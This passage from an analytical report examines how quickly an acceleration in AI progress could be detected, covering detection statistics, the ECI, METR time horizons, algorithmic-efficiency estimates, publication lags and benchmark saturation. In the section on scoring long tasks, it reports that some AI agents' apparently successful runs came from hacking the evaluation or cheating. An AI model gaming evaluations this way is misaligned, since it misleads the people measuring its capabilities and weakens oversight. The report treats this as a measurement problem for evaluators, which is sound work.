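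Checking after every reading also creates many chances for a false alarm. Requiring *z* standard errors corresponds to a CUSUM threshold of *z*²/2. At *z* = 2 and a reading every seven weeks, this guarantees only that false alarms average no more than about one a year, though the real rate is usually lower. At *z* = 3 the guarantee improves to one every twelve years, while the typical delay rises from 3.7 months to 4.8. The extra five weeks seem worth accepting, at least if an alarm would trigger costly measures.

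### Why it takes longer in practice

The formula assumes that the new line starts where the old one ended. If the level may also have jumped, the analyst has to ignore the level of the new readings and use only their slope. The 3 in the formula then becomes 12, and the delay grows by 59 percent, to 5.8 months in the example, or four whole readings. The table shows typical delays for three accelerations from a starting rate of 15 points a year.

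| New pace, ECI points a year | Reading every seven weeks | Weekly reading | Every seven weeks, allowing for a jump |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 7.6 months | 4.0 months | 12.1 months |
| 30 | 3.7 months | 1.9 months | 5.8 months |
| 60 | 1.8 months | 0.9 months | 2.8 months |

The smallest acceleration, roughly from a four-month to a three-month doubling time, takes the longest to detect but does the least harm before it is detected. The largest takes less than three months to detect, even with the allowance for a jump, but at one doubling a month, almost three doublings happen in that time.

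Nobody knows the old slope exactly either. *Asymptotically optimal sequential change detection for bounded means* gives a general bound for such cases, in which the delay depends on the possible old behaviour that most resembles the new one. Epoch AI's 90 percent interval for the recent ECI slope runs from 13 to 18 points a year. By analogy, an analyst would have to measure an acceleration against 18 points instead of 15. This lengthens the delay from 3.7 to 4.3 months for a rise to 30 points a year, and from 7.6 to 14 months for a rise to 20.

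The date of the break is also unknown, so analysts try many dates and keep the one that fits best. Because noise almost always makes some date look like a break, they have to demand stronger evidence. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, a short account of the research behind the ECI, notes that real accelerations may be more gradual than the sudden break in its test. If the pace rose evenly from 15 to 30 points over a year, the same kind of calculation gives a delay of 8.6 months, by which time the pace would already be about 26 points.

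Testing one model seven times averages out the test's random error, but not the model's own deviation from the trend, which is the same every time. If most of the noise comes from differences between models, seven weekly tests of one model reduce it little more than a single test would. The delay then stays near 3.7 months, and detecting an acceleration sooner requires testing more models.

In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) tested detection on simulated data. They created artificial models and benchmarks, doubled the pace of progress on a chosen date, and had a program fit a line with one break, placed wherever it fitted best. The program raised an alarm if the slope after the break was more than a set multiple of the slope before it. Detection took two to three months when noise was moderate and all models accelerated. With eight times as much noise,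 it took 4.1 times as long on average, close to the factor of 4 that the formula predicts. However, the size of the acceleration hardly affected detection time, which contradicts the formula. This may be because the alarm rule depends on the ratio of the slopes but not on how uncertain that ratio is.

In simulations without any acceleration, the program raised a false alarm 38 percent of the time on average, and up to 54 percent under some conditions. Ho and colleagues therefore see the program as a way to pick out cases for closer investigation. They suggest that methods from sequential testing, the field that includes CUSUM, could make it more reliable.

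### How long it took to establish the acceleration of 2024

METR and Epoch AI each took well over a year to establish that progress had sped up in 2024.

When METR published its first time-horizon estimates in March 2025, it noticed that models from 2024 onward followed a steeper trend than earlier ones, with a doubling time of perhaps four months. Because the steeper trend rested on only a handful of models, it was only weak evidence of an acceleration.

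METR revised the estimate ten months later in *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), enlarging its set of tasks from 170 to 228 and re-estimating 14 of its 33 models. The estimated doubling time fell from 165 days to 131 for models since 2023, and from 109 to 89 for models since 2024. The intervals for the two estimates since 2023 overlap (129 to 211 days and 107 to 161), and METR gave no intervals for the estimates since 2024.

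Some of this apparent speed-up came from the new tasks. They lowered the estimated horizons of two GPT-4 versions by 35 and 57 percent and raised GPT-5's by 55 percent, which made the trend line steeper. METR thinks the new tasks probably differ slightly in difficulty from the old ones. It had also measured how long people need for only five of the 31 longest tasks, and estimated the rest. But on the old tasks, the doubling time for models since 2024 was already 109 days, far below the seven months for the full record. The revision therefore affects the estimated size of the acceleration more than the evidence that one occurred.

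Epoch AI used data up to December 2025 to date the break in the ECI to 8 April 2024, 20 months earlier. It started with 149 models and kept only the 17 that set a new record when they came out. It then tried 5,000 possible break dates and chose the one where two connected straight lines fitted best.

Two lines always fit at least as well as one, so Epoch AI used two statistical criteria that penalise the additional parameters. Both favoured two lines, and the stricter one gave a Bayes factor of 5.7, meaning that the data are 5.7 times as likely under two lines as under one. When Epoch AI resampled the data at random 2,000 times, the stricter criterion favoured two lines about 80 percent of the time and the other did so 90 percent of the time.

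The exact date is more precise than the data allow. Its 90 percent interval runs from March 2023 to August 2024, and the interval for the speed-up runs from 1.3 to 3.1 times. Only six of the 17 record-setting models came out before the break, so there was little evidence about the old slope. Ho and colleagues ran their own detection program on the real data and also found a break in April 2024. But the slope rose by a factor of 1.95, just under their alarm threshold of 2, so the program would not have raised an alarm.

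METR's data do not settle the date either. Epoch AI found a break in the time horizon in October 2024, half a year after the one in the ECI. *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a similar fit to METR's record-setting models. When the author repeatedly refitted the trend with a random fifth of the data removed, the median date for the break was April 2024, but the 5th percentile was the beginning of 2023. The author ran this test after a commenter with long experience of such fits warned that the position of the break is rarely stable.

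Another commenter objected that the post's statistical criterion was arbitrary. He would rather start from subjective odds, such as four to one in favour of a single line, and update them. Epoch AI's Bayes factor of 5.7 would turn those odds into about 1.4 to one in favour of a break, so the ECI data alone would barely convince such a sceptic after 20 months.

The time horizon is further evidence, but it may not be independent. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that people design benchmarks around the models of the day, so a shared flaw in measurement could explain why both measures accelerated in 2024. This is a serious objection to counting the two as separate confirmations, but it is less convincing as a complete explanation because nobody has identified a flaw that would make both accelerate at about the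 same time.

Epoch AI's original analysis also didn't compare the break with a smoothly accelerating curve, but its broader April 2026 study did. That study tested eight curve shapes by how well each predicted held-out data. It then repeated the test on daily values interpolated between releases, to avoid mistaking more frequent releases for faster progress. The only measure that showed no acceleration was an index built from WeirdML, a set of machine-learning tasks that allows a model only five attempts and no outside tools. The index had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so the test could easily have missed a break. The three measures that did accelerate consist mainly of programming and mathematics, so even two years after the probable date of the change, it was unclear how general the speed-up was.

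The formula suggests that careful monitoring could have detected the change sooner, but still not quickly. The slope rose by about seven points a year, a new record came about every eight weeks, and Epoch AI's intervals for leading models of 2024 imply noise of around 3 points. With these values, the delay is eight and a half months, or thirteen and a half if a jump had to be ruled out. An analyst with a finished index could have noticed the change sometime between the end of 2024 and May 2025, around the time of METR's hint. But Ho and colleagues didn't publish the method behind the index until December 2025.

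### Three months of data in 2026

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 less than three months after Opus 4.5, and Mythos, a model with striking hacking abilities, about two months later. In the spring of 2026, the writer Benjamin Todd concluded in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that an acceleration might have begun but that it was too early to tell.

Todd's best evidence was Anthropic's internal version of the ECI, which showed Mythos making about six months of progress in two months. Outside estimates on Epoch AI's own scale put the model roughly on trend. Todd thought the two indices might weight tasks differently. A commenter replied that the outside estimates were Anthropic's scores converted to Epoch's scale, so there was only one measurement.

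METR's time horizon estimates could not show whether progress had accelerated. At 50 percent success, the estimate for Opus 4.6 was slightly above the trend but well within the uncertainty. At 80 percent, it was on trend or slightly below. METR had no result for Mythos yet. Todd expected its horizon to be about 40 hours at 50 percent success, longer than any task in METR's set.

He considered four explanations for the high score. First, it could be a fluke, or Anthropic could be catching up after trailing on the index. Second, Anthropic could have increased its training compute by an unusual amount that it could not repeat each time. Mythos cost about five times as much to use, which suggests a much larger model. Third, AI systems could be learning general skills that make long tasks easier and easier. Fourth, AI systems could already be speeding up Anthropic's research.

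Todd thought the most plausible explanation was a fluke or a large training run. He doubted that AI had sped up the research enough, because Anthropic's staff only had Opus 4.6 beforehand and estimated that it made them about twice as productive. He suspected that even this estimate was too high. The staff reported a fourfold gain from Mythos, but Ryan Greenblatt put it closer to 1.6 times. Because research also needs computing power, Todd estimated that a 1.6-fold productivity gain would make overall progress only about 1.2 times as fast.

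An indicator that adds up groups growing at different speeds can accelerate even if none of the groups does, because the faster-growing ones become a larger share of the total. The combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. This looked like independent support for an acceleration. But OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, so the total accelerates as Anthropic's share rises, even if neither company changes pace.

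Todd's caution was justified on the data he had. If Anthropic's pace had tripled, and its index behaved like the ECI with the noise assumed above, a single model would have been about five points above the trend, or two and a half times the noise. That is a good reason to suspect a change, but one reading can't show whether the pace tripled or the index jumped once. Distinguishing the two would have taken about 3.7 months by the formula, and three new models when counted in whole readings.

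Todd wanted to watch several things over the next three months, including METR's 80 percent horizon for Mythos and whether the next one or two big releases were also above trend. METR concluded in November, roughly half a year after he wrote, that progress at Anthropic had about doubled, and it drew on evidence from inside the company that he did not have.

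## Algorithmic-efficiency estimates, surveys and research papers

When Mythos scored above the trend in the spring of 2026, Todd could not tell whether Anthropic had trained a much larger model or found better methods. Algorithmic efficiency separates the two, because it measures the progress that extra computing power does not explain. It should also be the clearest sign of a feedback loop driven by better software. But outsiders can estimate algorithmic efficiency only late and very roughly. Much of the other evidence published in papers, surveys and yearly reports is late too.

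### How researchers estimate efficiency

Researchers need three facts about each model: how much compute its developer used to train it, how well it performs, and when it came out. In their December 2025 paper on the method behind the ECI, Ho and colleagues assume that as long as the algorithms and data stay the same, a model's capability *C* rises in a straight line with the logarithm of its training compute *F*:

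$C = k \log F + b$.

The slope *k* is the gain from more compute, and *b* reflects the quality of the algorithms and data.

The paper estimates *k* from families of models that a developer trained by the same recipe at several sizes, so that only the amount of compute differs. Subtracting *k* log *F* from any other model's score then gives its *b*. The paper does this for models that led the field when they were released, and measures how fast *b* rises. If *b* rises by Δ*b* in a year, developers need exp(Δ*b*/*k*) times less compute to reach the same score. With *k* at 0.168 and Δ*b* at 0.297, the compute needed falls about sixfold each year.

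Because *k* appears in an exponent, small errors in it can change the estimate a lot. Only three model families had enough data, all of them versions of Meta's LLaMA with four models each. The slope from LLaMA 2 alone gives a fourfold fall in compute per year, while LLaMA 3.1 gives a 20-fold fall. Ho and colleagues distrust the LLaMA 3.1 result but found no good reason to drop it, so their range for the yearly fall is 1- to 50-fold. Meta released these families between February 2023 and July 2024, so the slope behind the December 2025 estimate came from models at least 16 months old.

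A simpler method does not use *k*. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026), by Anson Ho, calls it "lines on a graph". The analyst picks a level of performance, plots the models that reached it with less and less compute, and measures how steeply the line falls. Each line usually rests on a handful of models, and some lines imply absurd rates, such as a 30,000-fold fall in compute per year. The result also depends on the chosen level. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022) found that the compute needed to classify images with 60 percent accuracy halved every 7.7 months, but the compute needed for 88 percent accuracy halved every 0.67 months.

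### Why secrecy about compute causes delay

A new model can't enter the calculation until evaluators have tested it on enough benchmarks. Ho and colleagues left out models with scores on three or fewer. Estimating *k* also requires a developer to release several sizes of the same model and disclose how it trained them, which the leading companies have little reason to do.

Compute is the hardest fact to get. If a developer publishes a model's number of parameters *N* and the amount of training data *D*, outsiders can quickly estimate its training compute as roughly 6*ND*. The leading companies mostly keep these numbers secret, so outsiders have to infer compute from what they can learn about the chips, the length of the training run or the price of the finished model. They may have to revise their estimates when more details come out.

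The problem is getting worse because the newest models, which would be the first to show an acceleration, have the poorest data. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) describes compute estimates for models since 2024 as uncertain, and lists those models' training compute among the data that AI companies should publish.

Another gap is post-training, the training that follows the main run and turns an ordinary language model into a reasoning model. According to Epoch AI, there is too little public data on post-training compute to work out a trend, and none of the estimates it reviewed fully captures post-training progress. This is a serious weakness for early warning, since reasoning models probably caused the acceleration of 2024. The companies know how much compute they use and could calculate their own efficiency every week.

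### Rival estimates

Much of the later work builds on *Algorithmic progress in language models*, by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024). They collected more than 400 models from about 200 papers, but only 231 had the information they needed. They fitted a scaling law to those 231, a formula that predicts a model's errors from its size and its training data, and modified it so that better algorithms make each parameter and each piece of data count for more every year. They estimated that the compute needed for a given performance halved every 8.4 months between 2012 and 2023, with a 95 percent interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. Others usually round this to a threefold fall per year, which means halving every 7.6 months.

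MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) reports much faster progress. Its author works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. The paper applies the lines-on-a-graph method to models from 2023 to 2025 to estimate catch-up progress, the fall in compute needed to match a level that an earlier model has already reached. The compute needed fell 16-fold per year on the median line, and 60-fold on an average weighted by the author's judgement of each line. The paper leaves out closed models without good compute estimates, which its author expects makes the result too low.

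Catch-up progress can also speed up for reasons that have little to do with frontier research. One is distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one, called the teacher. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97 percent of its teacher's capabilities with about 3 percent of the teacher's training compute. The small model's compute total does not include the compute used to train the teacher.

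*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) raises the more basic problem that measured efficiency may rise simply because developers buy more chips, even if nobody has a new idea. A spending boom could then trigger a warning meant to detect faster research. Hans Gundlach and his co-authors retrained older kinds of models with and without particular innovations, and found that some innovations save more compute the larger the training run. Epoch AI reports that in these experiments the transformer, the design behind today's language models, was 6.3 times as efficient as its predecessor at 10¹⁵ operations and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. The switch to transformers and a better balance between model size and data could account for most of the progress between 2017 and 2023. The evidence is limited, since the largest experiments used about 10¹⁸ operations and the conclusions extend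 to training runs 100,000 times as large.

Several new estimates came out in 2026. Epoch AI found that the error bars in the literature ran from 1.1 to 300 times a year, and Ho's personal best guess was ten times, with an 80 percent interval of 2 to 50. Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* put algorithmic progress at only about 1.6 times a year when data and model size stay fixed. In October, *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) combined four earlier estimates to get about 2.5 times a year. One of those estimates tracks the compute needed to run a model rather than train it. It covers April 2024 to November 2025, so even the newest data were eleven months old by then.

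| Estimate | Data | Yearly fall in compute | Range | Doubling time of efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, March 2024 | 2012–2023 | 2.7 times | 1.8 to 6.4 times | 8.4 months |
| *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, November 2025 | 2012–2023 | 2.2 times | – | 10.4 months |
| Ho and colleagues, December 2025 | to autumn 2025 | 6 times | 1 to 50 times | 4.6 months |
| MIRI, December 2025 | 2023–2025 | 16 to 60 times | 2 to 200 times (forecast for the next year) | 3 to 2 months |
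| Epoch AI, February 2026 | judgement from the literature | 10 times | 2 to 50 times | 3.6 months |
| Tadepalli, October 2026 | four earlier estimates | 2.5 times | 1.5 to 7.5 times | 9 months |

The two estimates from December 2025 differ by more than the change a warning would have to catch. One has compute needs falling sixfold per year, the other 60-fold. At the higher rate, efficiency doubles 2.3 times as fast. An institute that switched from the first method to the second would seem to find an acceleration about as large as the one METR found at Anthropic.

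In date order, the published figures appear to show efficiency doubling every eight months in early 2024 and every two or three months by the end of 2025. Part of that speedup may be real, because the MIRI data begin about where the older data end. But the older estimate covers only the main training run, while the newer one includes post-training and measures catch-up progress. It is impossible to tell from the figures how much of the difference comes from this change in what is measured.

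Using one method consistently helps, but not enough to give early warning. If the pace had doubled in the 2024 study, the halving time would have fallen from 8.4 months to 4.2, which is barely outside the 95 percent interval. Ho and colleagues also tested for a change of pace by comparing the years before and after various cut-off dates. They found a pronounced difference only at the start of 2017, and warn that the test is too weak to detect smaller changes and unreliable over short periods.

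The statistical model may also be wrong, because it assumes that all developers have equally good software at any given time. Ho writes that, according to the researcher Parker Whitfill, dropping this assumption could make the estimated growth rate up to nine times slower.

### How long publication takes

The organisers of surveys and trials know exactly when they collected their data, but can take a long time to publish it. AI Impacts, which surveys AI researchers about the future of the field, collected answers in December 2024 and published them in September 2026. A randomised trial of whether AI helps novices with laboratory biology ran from June to August 2025, and its results came out in February 2026. Stanford University's AI Index, a yearly collection of statistics, comes out each spring and mainly describes the previous calendar year.

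The next table shows how much METR's time horizon would grow during each of these delays if it doubled every four months. Survey answers and trial results don't themselves double, but the AI systems they concern keep improving before the results are published. For the AI Index, the table assumes data up to the end of December and publication in April.

| Publication | End of data | Published | Delay | Growth in the time horizon meanwhile |
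|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts survey of 2023, preprint | autumn 2023 | January 2024 | 3 months | 1.7 times |
| Same survey, journal article | autumn 2023 | October 2025 | 24 months | 64 times |
| AI Impacts survey of 2024 | December 2024 | September 2026 | 21 months | 38 times |
| Novice biology trial | August 2025 | February 2026 | 6 months | 2.8 times |
| Stanford's AI Index | December | April | 4 months | 2 times |

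A preprint is a paper that researchers put online before other experts have reviewed it for a journal. Releasing the 2023 survey as a preprint cut its delay from about two years to three months. Nearly all the efficiency estimates above were also preprints or blog posts, so peer review explains little of their delay. Preprint readers do without the error-checking that peer review provides, at least at first.

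Survey results can be late even without peer review if researchers wait a long time to publish them. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) at the research institute RAND, still cited answers from 2023 as the latest large survey of experts, although AI Impacts had collected newer ones more than a year earlier. By the time the newer answers appeared in September 2026, the 2023 answers were almost three years old and came from people who had never used a reasoning model. At a four-month doubling time, almost three years is nearly nine doublings, or growth of more than 400-fold.

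The March 2024 estimate of algorithmic efficiency used data up to 2023. By the time Ho's next estimate came out in December 2025, those data were about 23 months old. If efficiency doubled every 4.6 months, it grew 32-fold over that period. A 23-month gap would be too long for a one-year warning window, even with no detection delay or response time.

The long data period adds further delay. An average growth rate for 2012 to 2023 best describes the pace around the beginning of 2018, or somewhat later because most of the models came from the later years. Even if Ho and colleagues had published on the last day of 2023, their figure would have described the pace several years earlier.

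Yearly reports can repeat old figures. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February 2026, estimated that algorithmic efficiency improves by a factor of roughly two to six a year, citing a 2024 study. That range matches the interval from the 2012–2023 data, which were then more than two years old. In June, *From AGI to ASI* (2026) used the sixfold figure from the previous December. In August, *The Closing Window* (2026) gave a range of 3 to 60 times, also from older work. None of these figures measured efficiency in 2026, and counting them as three independent readings would be a mistake.

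Figures in research papers can also go out of date within months. A footnote in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) gave the best model's 80 percent time horizon as 1 hour and 10 minutes "at the time of writing". The paper came out in March. The figure would have been more than three and a half hours by October if it had doubled every 4.2 months, the rate the UK AI Security Institute estimated for this measure.

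Sarma and colleagues warn that if transformative AI arrives in the late 2020s, "annual assessments will be too slow to inform decisions". They recommend following many indicators in real time. Language models wrote most of the first draft of their own report, and people directed, checked and revised it. This speeds up the writing, but reviewers still need time, and a drafting tool could not have shortened the three months in which the biology trial's participants did their work.

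### What slow research is still good for

A study published late can still explain why a faster indicator moved. If the ECI suddenly rises more steeply, experiments like those in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* can help show whether better methods or larger models are responsible. The results of such experiments remain useful for years because they concern how innovations behave at different scales. Ho and colleagues think experiments are better suited than their own statistics to measuring the gain from a particular innovation.

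Trials can show how well benchmark scores predict the practical help a model gives. Suppose a model answers biology questions well, but novices with access to it do no better in the laboratory than novices with an internet search. Evaluators should then read high scores on such questions more cautiously, including the scores of later models. The trial can't show that later models are harmless, because they may give much better help.

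Slow research can also provide thresholds to compare with faster data. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that AI progress would sustain its own acceleration if each additional point on the ECI raised the productivity of AI research by at least 15 percent. Based on what staff say about how much AI helps them, they estimate that each point has added about 9 percent since coding agents appeared, and that the effect has been growing. The threshold depends on uncertain estimates, including one of how fast algorithmic efficiency grows, but a company could compare it with new productivity data every month.

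Finally, such work shows which measurements are most worth improving. Tadepalli models an intelligence explosion that happens only if AI systems take over a growing share of research tasks and each unit of compute does a growing amount of work on those tasks. He drew the uncertain inputs at random 200,000 times, and an explosion followed in 49 percent of cases. The share was zero in the fifth of cases with the slowest efficiency growth and 85 percent in the fifth with the fastest. Knowing the rate of efficiency growth would remove 45 percent of the uncertainty about the outcome, while knowing all the other inputs together would remove 24 percent. The model leaves out the compute needed for experiments, so the 49 percent is not a forecast. But its results are a strong reason to put more effort into measuring efficiency growth than into further estimates of how fast time horizons grow, because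 knowing that rate alone would remove almost none of the uncertainty.

A narrower measure of efficiency can give results much faster. Cunningham and colleagues note that the time needed to train a model to the level of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5 a year, halving roughly every nine months. Anyone with a modest number of chips can repeat the test without having to guess how much compute a company used. However, GPT-2 is tiny by current standards. If the largest savings appear only in large training runs, this measure could entirely miss an acceleration at the leading companies.

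## Benchmarks and capability indices

Benchmarks test the leading companies' models directly, and evaluators can sometimes publish a score on the day a model comes out. But if progress speeds up when scores are already near the maximum, the benchmark may not show it.

### The life of a benchmark

Benchmark designers write tasks and a scoring rule. They usually also have people attempt the tasks, to check that they are solvable and to set a human baseline. Then they release the benchmark, ideally while the best models still fail nearly every task.

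ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzles from the ARC Prize Foundation, launched in March 2026. The foundation reports that people can solve all the puzzles, while the best AI model at launch scored 0.5 percent. Claude Opus 5 scored 30 percent in July, and GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent on 3 September.

FrontierMath Tier 4, Epoch AI's collection of research-level mathematics problems, went from launch to saturation in 14 months. The best score was about 5 percent at launch in July 2025. According to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (September 2026), GPT-6 Astra reached 97.6 percent and then solved the last problem that no AI system had solved before, after which Epoch AI declared the tier saturated.

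Errors in benchmark problems often go unnoticed until models are good enough to expose them. In June 2026, Epoch AI released a corrected version of FrontierMath that addressed errors in 42 percent of the problems and left 43 of the original 50 in Tier 4. The correction came eleven months after Tier 4 launched, and the corrected tier lasted only three more months.

SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real programming problems, stopped being useful before any model reached a perfect score. OpenAI audited 138 problems that models often failed to solve and found that at least 59.4 percent, or about 82, had tests that reject correct solutions. If those tests rejected every correct solution, a perfect programmer would score about 84 percent. The audit also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training, which raises scores. OpenAI dropped the benchmark in February 2026.

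| Benchmark | Launch | Later state | Time from launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | August 2024 | OpenAI dropped it in February 2026 | 18 months |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | July 2025 | Epoch AI declared it saturated in September 2026 | 14 months |
| METR's Time Horizon 1.1 tasks | January 2026 | METR warned in May 2026 that values above 16 hours were unreliable | 3 months |
| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | Best like-for-like score was 62.7 percent in September 2026 | 5 months |

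Newer benchmarks can take longer to build than they stay useful. The ARC Prize Foundation previewed ARC-AGI-3 eight months before the launch, so the puzzles took at least that long to make. METR published Time Horizon 1.1 ten months after its first estimates, and within 14 weeks the new tasks were too easy to measure the strongest models well.

### Why percentages distort the pace

A benchmark score usually follows an S-shaped curve. It rises slowly while nearly every task is too hard, quickly in the middle, and slowly again near the top. A common formula for the expected score is

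$\text{score} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha(C-D)}}$,

where *C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, and α describes how sharply scores rise with capability. Steady growth in *C* therefore looks like an acceleration in the lower half of the curve and a slowdown in the upper half.

The best score on ARC-AGI-3 rose by about seven percentage points a month between March and July 2026, and by about 24 points a month between July and September. These percentages alone aren't enough to show that progress sped up. If the S-curve applies and α is 1, capability grew at nearly the same rate in both periods, by 1.1 units a month in the first and 1.0 in the second, even though the score rose about three times as fast in the second. This calculation is rough, because a score of 0.5 percent is a poor measure of a model's capability and ARC-AGI-3 also rewards solving puzzles in few moves.

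Near a benchmark's ceiling, noise is the main problem. Suppose a benchmark has 43 equally hard problems. The standard error of a model's estimated capability is about 0.3 units if it solves about half of them and about 1.0 if it solves 42. Detection delay grows with noise to the power of two thirds, so an analyst would need about 2.2 times as long to notice the same acceleration at 42 solved as at half. If a model solves all 43, its score sets no upper limit on its capability.

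### How METR measures a time horizon

METR's time horizon has no fixed maximum, since a task can always be longer, but in practice it is limited by the longest tasks that METR has built and can trust.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. METR pays skilled professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt most of the tasks, and takes the geometric mean of their successful times as the length of each task. An AI model then makes six attempts at every task. METR fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the length of the task, which can be written as

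$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1+(t/h)^{\beta}}$.

Here *t* is the length of the task, *h* is the 50 percent time horizon, and β describes how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, that chance is one half.

The curve relating success rate to task length is quite flat. METR first estimated Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon at nearly five hours for 50 percent success and 27 minutes for 80 percent, which implies a slope (β) of about 0.58. If the model had succeeded on 40 percent of the nearly five-hour tasks instead of 50 percent, with a matching fall at other lengths, its 50 percent horizon would have been half as long. A modest error in success rates can therefore halve or double the estimated horizon.

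A task's length also explains only part of its difficulty. On tasks that take people 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. METR therefore needs many tasks of each length to average out these differences. In January 2026, only five of its 228 tasks took people 16 hours or more.

### Longer tasks take longer to measure

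A METR evaluation consists of about 1,000 runs, which could in theory finish in a day. It usually takes at least one to two weeks because staff have to set up the model, fix broken tasks and infrastructure, repeat runs, and check suspicious successes for cheating.

Timing people takes much more work. Three successful attempts at a 16-hour task require 48 hours of expert labour, and three at a 40-hour task require 120. Timing thirty 40-hour tasks this way would take 3,600 hours, almost two working years, even if nobody failed. The Star's *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026) describes METR as a 30-person organisation, so it can't easily take on a workload that doubles every time the horizon doubles.

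A larger budget can fund more attempts in parallel, but it can't make one person finish a long task sooner. If the horizon is now around 40 hours and doubles every four months, it will reach four months of full-time work in about 16 months. After that, timing one expert on a task as long as the horizon would take longer than the horizon takes to double.

METR has therefore relied increasingly on estimates of how long tasks take humans. This saves months, but it makes the scale least certain for the longest tasks, which matter most for detecting an acceleration.

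Long benchmark tasks are easier to build for some kinds of work than for others. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) for March to June describes MirrorCode, a benchmark METR made with Epoch AI. An AI agent has to recreate a complex program in another programming language without seeing the source code, and current agents can complete some tasks that would take people weeks. The result is easy to check against the original program, but AI research involves much more than copying existing programs.

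### What happened when models reached the ceiling

METR's January update more than doubled the number of tasks lasting at least eight hours, but METR's *Progress Report* (2026) for December to February called the expanded set nearly saturated.

The uncertainty was already large in February. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) put Claude Opus 4.6 at around 12 hours, with a 95 percent interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. That range covers 3.6 doublings, or more than 14 months of progress at one doubling every four months. If each new model's estimate had independent errors of this size, and a new model arrived every seven weeks, detecting a doubling of the pace would typically take about six and a half months, compared with 3.7 months in the ECI example, which assumed less noise.

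METR evaluated an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in March but didn't add it to the public chart until 8 May, five to ten weeks later. The estimated time horizon was "at least 16 hours", and METR added its warning about longer horizons the same day. In June, its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol produced three incompatible values, none of which METR considered robust.

Cheating makes long tasks harder to score. METR found that in some apparently successful runs on these tasks, the agent had hacked the evaluation or cheated in another way. An evaluator can count these runs as failures, count them as successes or exclude them. When the success curve is flat and there are few long tasks, that choice can change the estimated time horizon considerably.

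METR's updates also became less frequent. Between August 2025 and May 2026, METR never went longer than eight weeks without adding a model to its chart. It added GPT-5.3-Codex 15 days after release but took 11 weeks to add Gemini 3 Pro. In August 2026, the latest model on the chart was still Mythos Preview, and GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Grok 4.3 had no values. METR says it may skip releases entirely because its capacity is limited.

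Other time-horizon measures can also saturate. One uses tasks that models must solve without writing out their reasoning. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* reports that Astra nearly saturated these tasks, so its 50 percent horizon could only be placed between eight minutes and an hour. The same authors had predicted that such horizons could exceed seven minutes by 2028. Astra clearly beat that prediction, but the range spans three doublings, so it is of little use for measuring the next change of pace.

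### METR's November update

On 20 November 2026, METR extended its measurements with *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which evaluated public models on skills relevant to AI research. The update added much longer tasks and some that require judgement.

*AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites The Information's report that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this time horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. These are the latest figures, but most of the human completion times for the new tasks are estimates. Astra had also been out for 11 weeks by then, and at that pace the horizon would grow by more than half in 11 weeks.

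Results on the judgement tasks were weaker. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and that models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But models have improved at designing evaluations. Faisal reports that METR rated Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", whereas all models from a year earlier were "clearly below the bar".

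These tasks cover work that matters for automating AI research, but they are few, and ratings such as "borderline" are too coarse to show whether progress is accelerating. METR can currently measure the pace of progress fairly well only for tasks with checkable answers.

In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Naam quantifies his objection that real work is messier than benchmark tasks. He calculates that, at 80 percent success, the benchmark-based time horizon is 33 times as long as the horizon for employees' own tasks at OpenAI and 41 times as long as the one at Google. However, he derives the benchmark figures from capability index scores instead of using METR's direct measurements, so conversion errors could explain some of the gap.

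There is better evidence that METR's doubling times can remain stable despite errors in human timing. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the estimates while allowing for failed attempts and uncertain human times, and the doubling times changed by less than 10 percent in every variation. The horizons themselves were much less stable. A systematic timing error as large as the typical difference between people would shift them by a factor of 2.3.

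Doubling the estimated length of every task doubles every horizon but leaves the trend unchanged. Errors that grow with task length are a bigger problem. If METR's estimates were right for short tasks but double the true length for the longest ones, a model that moved from the short tasks to the long ones would seem to gain an extra doubling, equal to four months of progress at the recent pace. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR gives harder tasks to stronger experts, which would be another version of this problem.

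### How the ECI combines benchmarks

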